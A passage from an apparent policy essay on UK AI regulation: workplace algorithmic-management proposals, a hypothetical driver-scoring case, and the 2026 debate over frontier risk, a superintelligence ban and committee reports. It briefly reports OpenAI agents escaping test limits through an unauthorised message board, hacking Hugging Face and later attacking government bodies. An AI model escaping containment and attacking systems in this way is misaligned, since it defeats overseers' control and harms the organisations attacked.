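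The findings on job quality matter more for regulation. The researchers found that new technology often made work more routine and intense, and gave workers less discretion. Older digital tools were associated with better outcomes overall, but some newer ones, especially AI, were not. Outcomes were better in firms that involved their staff closely. These are associations, and a well-run firm may both consult its workers and choose better software. The findings support consultation but do not prove that a legal duty to consult would produce the same benefits.

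The review called for a Responsible Innovation and AI Act, which would put general principles into law and encourage organisations, starting with large firms, to assess serious risks in advance. The proposal is much broader than the 2020 focus on the workplace. In a chapter written with Gilbert and two colleagues, Thomas rejects the ideas that technology's effects on work are predetermined and that faster adoption will solve the country's problems.

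IFOW then supported amendments to the Employment Rights Bill that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, moved in June 2025. They would have required an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured study of how an automated system may affect people, made before and during its use. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Employment Rights Bill Probing Amendments* (2025) describes what an employer would have to do:

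1. Record what the system is for, how it works and how the employer will measure its effects.
2. Assess significant risks to workers' rights, pay, access to work, contracts and health.
3. Consult the people likely to be affected and their representatives.
4. Set out training, adjustments or other measures to reduce the risks.
5. Monitor the system and repeat the assessment at least every 12 months, after any substantial change and when evidence of unforeseen harm emerges.

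Baroness Jones, the minister, replied that data protection law already requires employers, among other duties, to inform workers about serious decisions based solely on automated processing. She also wanted proper consultation on the new technology before the government legislated. But much workplace software only advises a manager, so a rule about "solely" automated decisions can fail to cover it. Clement-Jones's amendments would have covered both fully automated and software-assisted decisions, and would have applied before harm occurred instead of leaving workers to seek redress afterwards.

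A harder objection is that small and medium-sized firms might buy a standard template and comply only on paper, since the Pissarides Review itself found that most were not ready to govern AI. IFOW would address this by introducing the law in stages, with practical support. That seems sensible, though people who work for small firms would wait longest for protection.

Thomas has talked more about jobs and skills than about legal duties in 2026. IFOW's research for the London taskforce found that about 600,000 Londoners, many of them in clerical jobs, work in occupations with high exposure to AI and little capacity to adapt. "But this is not destiny," she said in the Mayor of London's *Mayor backs £30m investment to help London shape the future of work* (2026), arguing that redesigned AI, business and skills policies could move people into good work. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, accepted proposals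 for an early-warning system, a partnership to redesign jobs and a scheme linking employers with young people. None of these puts a legal duty on employers, and a mayor has no power to make employment law. City Hall gave IFOW a grant for the research, according to IFOW's *Mayor of London accepts all AI and Jobs Taskforce recommendations*, so the mayor's acceptance is not an independent check on the findings.

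National government has moved in the same direction, setting up an AI and the Future of Work Unit in January 2026 and appointing Kate Dearden as Minister for the Future of Work in July. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Building government capacity for the future of work* (2026) presents both as steps towards what the Pissarides Review recommended. They establish responsibility for the subject within government but do not change employers' obligations.

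Gilbert's focus has moved closer to the ODI's. The Institute for the Future of Work's *June Newsletter* (2026) describes her argument that AI developers are absorbing workers' know-how into foundation models, which could transfer value and capability overseas.

### Software that flags workers for discipline

Suppose a parcel company buys software that scores its drivers on late deliveries, idle time and customer complaints. Each week the software lists the lowest scorers, and a manager decides which of them to call to a disciplinary meeting. One driver keeps appearing on the list because her round is full of tower blocks and she needs extra breaks for a medical condition. The company may say that the safeguards for solely automated decisions don't apply, because a manager makes the final decision.

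None of the three bodies has written rules for this exact product, but their published proposals would lead to different demands:

| | ODI | Connected by Data | IFOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The supplier, and the company as holder of the data | The company, with its drivers and their union | The company, and the supplier under the 2020 proposal |
| Before launch | Check and document the data, including its gaps | Let drivers discuss whether and how to use the scores | Assess the risks, consult drivers and reduce the harm |
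| After launch | Maintain the data and be open about it | Keep drivers involved in decisions | Monitor the effects and reassess at least once a year |
| Main force behind it | Existing data and labour law, a proposed reporting duty and voluntary standards | Union and community pressure | Proposed legal duties and regulators' powers |

The ODI's approach would be the quickest way to find the fault in the data. If the supplier had to document what the scores leave out, the company could see that they didn't account for tower blocks. That alone wouldn't protect the driver's breaks, since the software may have recorded her idle time accurately.

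IFOW's assessment should identify both problems, because the company would have to look for effects on health and ask drivers about them before launch. Under the 2020 proposal, the company would also have to make reasonable adjustments to eliminate unlawful discrimination, and the union could demand an explanation on behalf of all the drivers. The driver would not have to prove alone that the system was unfair.

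Connected by Data's method might change how the software is used. Drivers could propose using the scores to redesign impossible rounds, but not in disciplinary meetings.

If the company corrected the scores and allowed for medical breaks, but still wanted to use the scores for discipline after the drivers had voted against it, nothing in the ODI's proposals would stop the company. The 2025 amendments would require it to consult the drivers but not to get their agreement, and the 2020 proposal would let regulators suspend a system only during an investigation. Tennison and Davies would give the drivers' vote the most weight but rely on the union to make the company respect it.

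## Frontier risk and present harm: where the leaders differ

The parcel driver is complaining about a present harm, since ordinary software treats her unfairly and she has few ways to challenge it. An example of frontier risk is an AI agent that escapes from a company's test and breaks into another firm's computers. The government's definition of AI safety covers both. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that experts still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them.

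The four institutes work mostly on present harm. That doesn't show what their leaders think about frontier risk, since someone can fear a catastrophe and still spend a career on employment law or data standards.

### The Bletchley summit

Shortly before the summit in November 2023, Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group coordinated an open letter to Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that called the event a missed opportunity. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed it, objecting that the summit gave large technology companies prominence and focused on remote dangers, while leaving out the workers and communities that AI already affected.

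Tennison was running Connected by Data at the time, so the letter is good evidence of what she wanted ministers to focus on, but weaker evidence of how dangerous she thinks frontier AI is. Someone who expected a disaster could also object to a summit that included so few unions and community groups.

Ada instead tried to use the summit to put pressure on the government. Birtwistle, not Kind or Bennett, gave the institute's response a week later, after a King's Speech that included no AI law. Research Live's *UK risking being ‘left behind’ on AI regulation without new laws* (2023) quotes him asking ministers to reconsider their white paper and data protection bill "through the lens of AI safety". He also said the government was weakening some existing safeguards. His comments do not show how seriously Kind or Bennett took the risk of catastrophe.

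### Marcus's incomplete narratives

Marcus gave her own view in September 2025, in the signed note that opens the Ada Lovelace Institute's strategy. She describes several competing accounts of AI. Some people would accept surveillance and the power of a few companies in return for an AI companion that does their drudgery. Others see an existential threat, "with all current harms overshadowed by potential future peril". Others see a clever novelty at best, and at worst a source of harm to people who are already vulnerable. She says each account will prove incomplete on its own.

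She does not dismiss the danger. In the note, she allows for an "unprecedented and likely uneven acceleration" in AI capabilities within years or decades, which could bring sweeping changes to society. But she also points out that scientists disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most mental tasks) is achievable. She gives no probabilities and doesn't discuss loss of control.

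This is closer to agnosticism than to scepticism. The note's weakness is that Marcus describes the existential account in its most extreme form, in which present harms hardly matter, and many people who worry about catastrophe don't believe that. The note also predates the AI agent incidents of 2026, so it is a poor guide to what she thinks now.

The disagreement may matter less in practice than it seems. Someone who feared loss of control would ask for much of what Ada already wants, such as safety requirements before a product is released.

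Birtwistle again spoke for Ada about the incidents in October 2026. He told Breese that such attacks happen "as a result of humans developing and deploying software, regardless of intent". That is a sensible basis for deciding liability, but it doesn't settle the harder question of whether the developers knew how to control the agents.

It is not safe to attribute a view on frontier risk to Shadbolt, Burke, Thomas or Gilbert. The ODI's papers on data and IFOW's proposals on work address other problems, and what they propose does not depend on frontier risk being small. Tennison's position is a little clearer, because her argument about who has the moral authority to make decisions also applies to dangerous models, where a company's risk-taking could affect everyone's safety. But her argument is about who should decide, and it is compatible with either a high or a low estimate of the danger.

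### The autumn of 2026

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got round the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described the incident in a letter to Narayan on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) and asked whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. Reports followed of agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

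Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill on 8 September to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, a possible future AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. He used a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, wrote to Burnham in support. They also wanted him to seek an international agreement through the G20. The government said the bill was not the right approach.

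Narayan, the AI minister, went further at Labour's conference later that month. He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

Neither of his reasons is convincing. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that the minister was overstating the law. Owners may sue a developer that trains a model on their material without a licence, but that is different from a ban, and a rich company could buy licences. The government is also trying to end the shortage of data centres. Officials estimate that capacity was 1.6 gigawatts in autumn 2024 and will reach between 3.3 and 6.3 gigawatts by 2030.

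Narayan (2026) was more flexible in a letter to the business committee on 23 September, saying he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". By 12 October he was promising to "legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government would look at using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities from AI that evades human oversight. It would also consider how to identify and report near misses.

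A week later ministers tabled an amendment to that bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as helping the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Much of the detail would come later in secondary legislation (rules that ministers make under an act), after consultation with industry.

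The biggest change came on 30 November, when Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans had to remain in control of AI. He had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026), and read parts of it to the committee. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) quotes those passages, in which the institute's officials said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The officials were highly uncertain but believed that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

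Burnham set out four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He presented them as the start of an international conversation before Britain's G20 presidency, so they are not yet binding. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The increase is so large that greater alertness probably explains at most part of it.

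### Two committees and what they would require

Two parliamentary committees had meanwhile recommended new laws. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, published a report on 14 September that begins with discrimination, privacy and the lack of redress. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, begins with frontier models, which the committee's members think are advancing faster than anyone can manage the risks. It identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and makes recommendations on each. The table groups all ten beside the human rights committee's proposals.

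| | Human rights committee | Business committee |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what is acceptable | Risk tiers in law; consultation on the list of banned practices | Definitions of acceptable harm and thresholds for risk |
| Inside the developer | Due diligence during design and development | Controls on training, containment and internal use; protection for whistleblowers |
| Before release | Prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights | Legal access to models; independent checks of safety claims; evidence of safety; safeguards for releases that no one can reverse |
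| After release | Disclosure and explanation of AI use; power to take systems off the market | Compulsory incident reports; power to restrict or halt a system |
| When people suffer harm | An effective remedy and a central place to raise concerns | Better rules on liability and redress |

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy and run the model, and the developer can't recall it. The human rights committee's power to withdraw a product would do little in that case.

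The human rights committee wants one new independent regulator to enforce the AI safety law it proposes. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) lists the regulator's proposed powers, which include writing codes of practice, demanding transparency and imposing sanctions. The business committee insists that ministers, who answer to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. Tennison would presumably want the public to have a more direct say in that decision than a general election gives it.

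The reports overlap more than their starting points suggest. Rijo quotes the human rights committee's proposal to prohibit very powerful systems, such as superintelligence, that risk "widespread and very serious harm", including by evading human control. The business committee wants a digital rights framework with protections and remedies, one of five approaches it thinks may all be necessary. The others are targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention.

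Ada gave evidence to the human rights inquiry, and that committee's view of who should bear responsibility is close to Ada's. The business committee's hearing on 13 October 2026 had no witness from any of the four institutes. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists former AI company staff and researchers, representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and officials, including the AI Security Institute's director. None of them had come to speak mainly for workers, patients or benefit claimants, though the hearing was one afternoon of a long inquiry.

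### The letter for a human rights law

The government was due to answer the human rights committee by 14 November but missed the deadline. The Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 1 December on its website, complains about the delay and asks Burnham for an AI Bill that would:

1. place mandatory duties on organisations throughout the life of an AI system;
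2. ban AI technologies that are fundamentally incompatible with human rights;
3. guarantee an independent regulator with enough power and money;
4. ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which Britain has signed;
5. contain no exemptions that would weaken the protection of rights.

The ten signatories are Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch, Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, Gina Neff of the Minderoo Centre, and representatives of Glitch, the 5Rights Foundation, Action for Race Equality, JUSTICE, Privacy International, the Public Law Project and the Trade Justice Movement. None of the four institutes' heads signed.

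A missing signature does not show that a director disagreed. The organisers may not have asked the director to sign, or the director may have preferred to make the case in other ways. The first and third demands are close to Ada's programme, so Marcus could probably accept at least those.

The letter does not mention superintelligence or loss of control. The second demand could cover a system that escapes human control, but the signatories' examples concern housing, welfare, asylum decisions and facial recognition in shops.

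### Does frontier risk crowd out present harm?

The case that attention to frontier risk distracts from present harm rests on limited time and attention. Parliament passes a limited number of laws each year, and officials writing rules for a handful of AI companies can't also be writing rules for automated hiring. Dramatic warnings attract ministers' attention more readily than a wrongly refused benefit claim. A House of Lords committee made a similar complaint in early 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*, its members thought the safety debate had focused too much on catastrophe and diverted attention from more immediate problems, although they also wanted mandatory safety tests.

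Events in 2026 give this argument some support. Within about three months of Onwurah's letter, the government announced new defences, amended a bill and set out principles on human control. In the same period it failed to answer a parliamentary report on discrimination and redress. Burnham's four principles don't mention either subject.

However, work on frontier risk and work on present harm often help each other. Both need information from the same companies and someone with the power to act on it. Sobel sponsors the superintelligence ban and chairs the committee that wants protection for workers and prisoners, so he at least sees no need to choose between the two. The Joint Committee on Human Rights also welcomed Narayan's promotion to a post that includes attending Cabinet, because it thought AI's higher profile gave the government a chance to protect rights.

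In the years before 2026, when frontier risk drew less attention, ministers talked mostly about growth, but neither laws on present harm nor the promised AI Bill moved forward. This is the best evidence against displacement, because laws on present harm should have advanced then if attention to frontier risk had been the main obstacle. The pursuit of growth is a more likely competitor, and Ada warns in its strategy that governments are trading existing protections for uncertain economic promises. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) similarly argue in *Expert Comment* that the public should demand more than promises of growth from companies that warn of existential risk.

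So frontier risk probably didn't cause the long delay, though it may now be affecting ministers' priorities. The response to the human rights committee will be an early test. Staffing and budgets would be better evidence than speeches. Moving officials from facial recognition or workplace rules to the Prime Minister's new AI Taskforce would clearly displace work on present harms. The charge of displacement would be hard to sustain if the Information Commissioner and the Equality and Human Rights Commission received more money for AI work while the taskforce grew.

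### Can one law serve both?

A single law is attractive because one model can cause both kinds of harm. The model that writes a hospital's discharge letters may also be able to find weaknesses in a power company's network. One regulator could demand the developer's test results once and use them to assess both risks. A single law would also make it harder for ministers to deal with the frightening cases and never return to the ordinary ones.

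The opposing argument is that the two problems need action at different times and against different organisations. The driver's problem begins when an employer uses a product, and thousands of employers may use something similar. The Hugging Face attack began during a test by one of a small number of developers. Requiring approval before a company provides or deploys a system might have come too late, since a company can argue that testing a system is neither providing nor deploying it. The human rights committee's due diligence duties would apply earlier, but the business committee's proposed controls on training, containment and internal use fit the incident better, although they would not help the driver.

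The remedies differ as well. The driver needs an explanation, a correction and perhaps compensation. During an attack, someone needs the authority to stop the agents within hours, and may have to keep the details secret until the victims have repaired their systems. That secrecy could be hard to reconcile with the Open Rights Group letter's demand for no exemptions that weaken rights.

Definition is also a problem. Gregor Schmid, a lawyer at Taylor Wessing, told Breese that superintelligence is "not a defined legal concept". The human rights committee partly avoids this by referring to the risk of serious harm, but a regulator would then have to measure that risk before the system existed or caused any damage. The AI Security Institute's doubts about current safety methods suggest that nobody can yet do this reliably. A ban could still work if the law required developers to prove that a system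 was controllable before building it. That rule would be much stricter than any an employer would face for scoring drivers.

The European Union has already put rules for high-risk uses and for the most powerful general-purpose models into one act, which the human rights committee calls a useful point of departure. A combined law is therefore possible, but whether it works depends on enforcement. Comparing how often and how quickly regulators act under each set of rules would help show this. If they pursued model developers but rarely helped individuals, or the reverse, Britain would have good reason to pass separate laws.

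The business committee's answer seems the most practical. The committee asks the government to explain how existing, proposed and new laws would work together, which allows for several acts with a common plan. A short frontier law could come first, since ministers now want powers over incidents and already have a bill in Parliament. The danger for the driver is that ministers would lose interest once it had passed. Campaigners could reduce that danger by insisting on a published timetable for the second law before they support the first, though it would not bind the next government.
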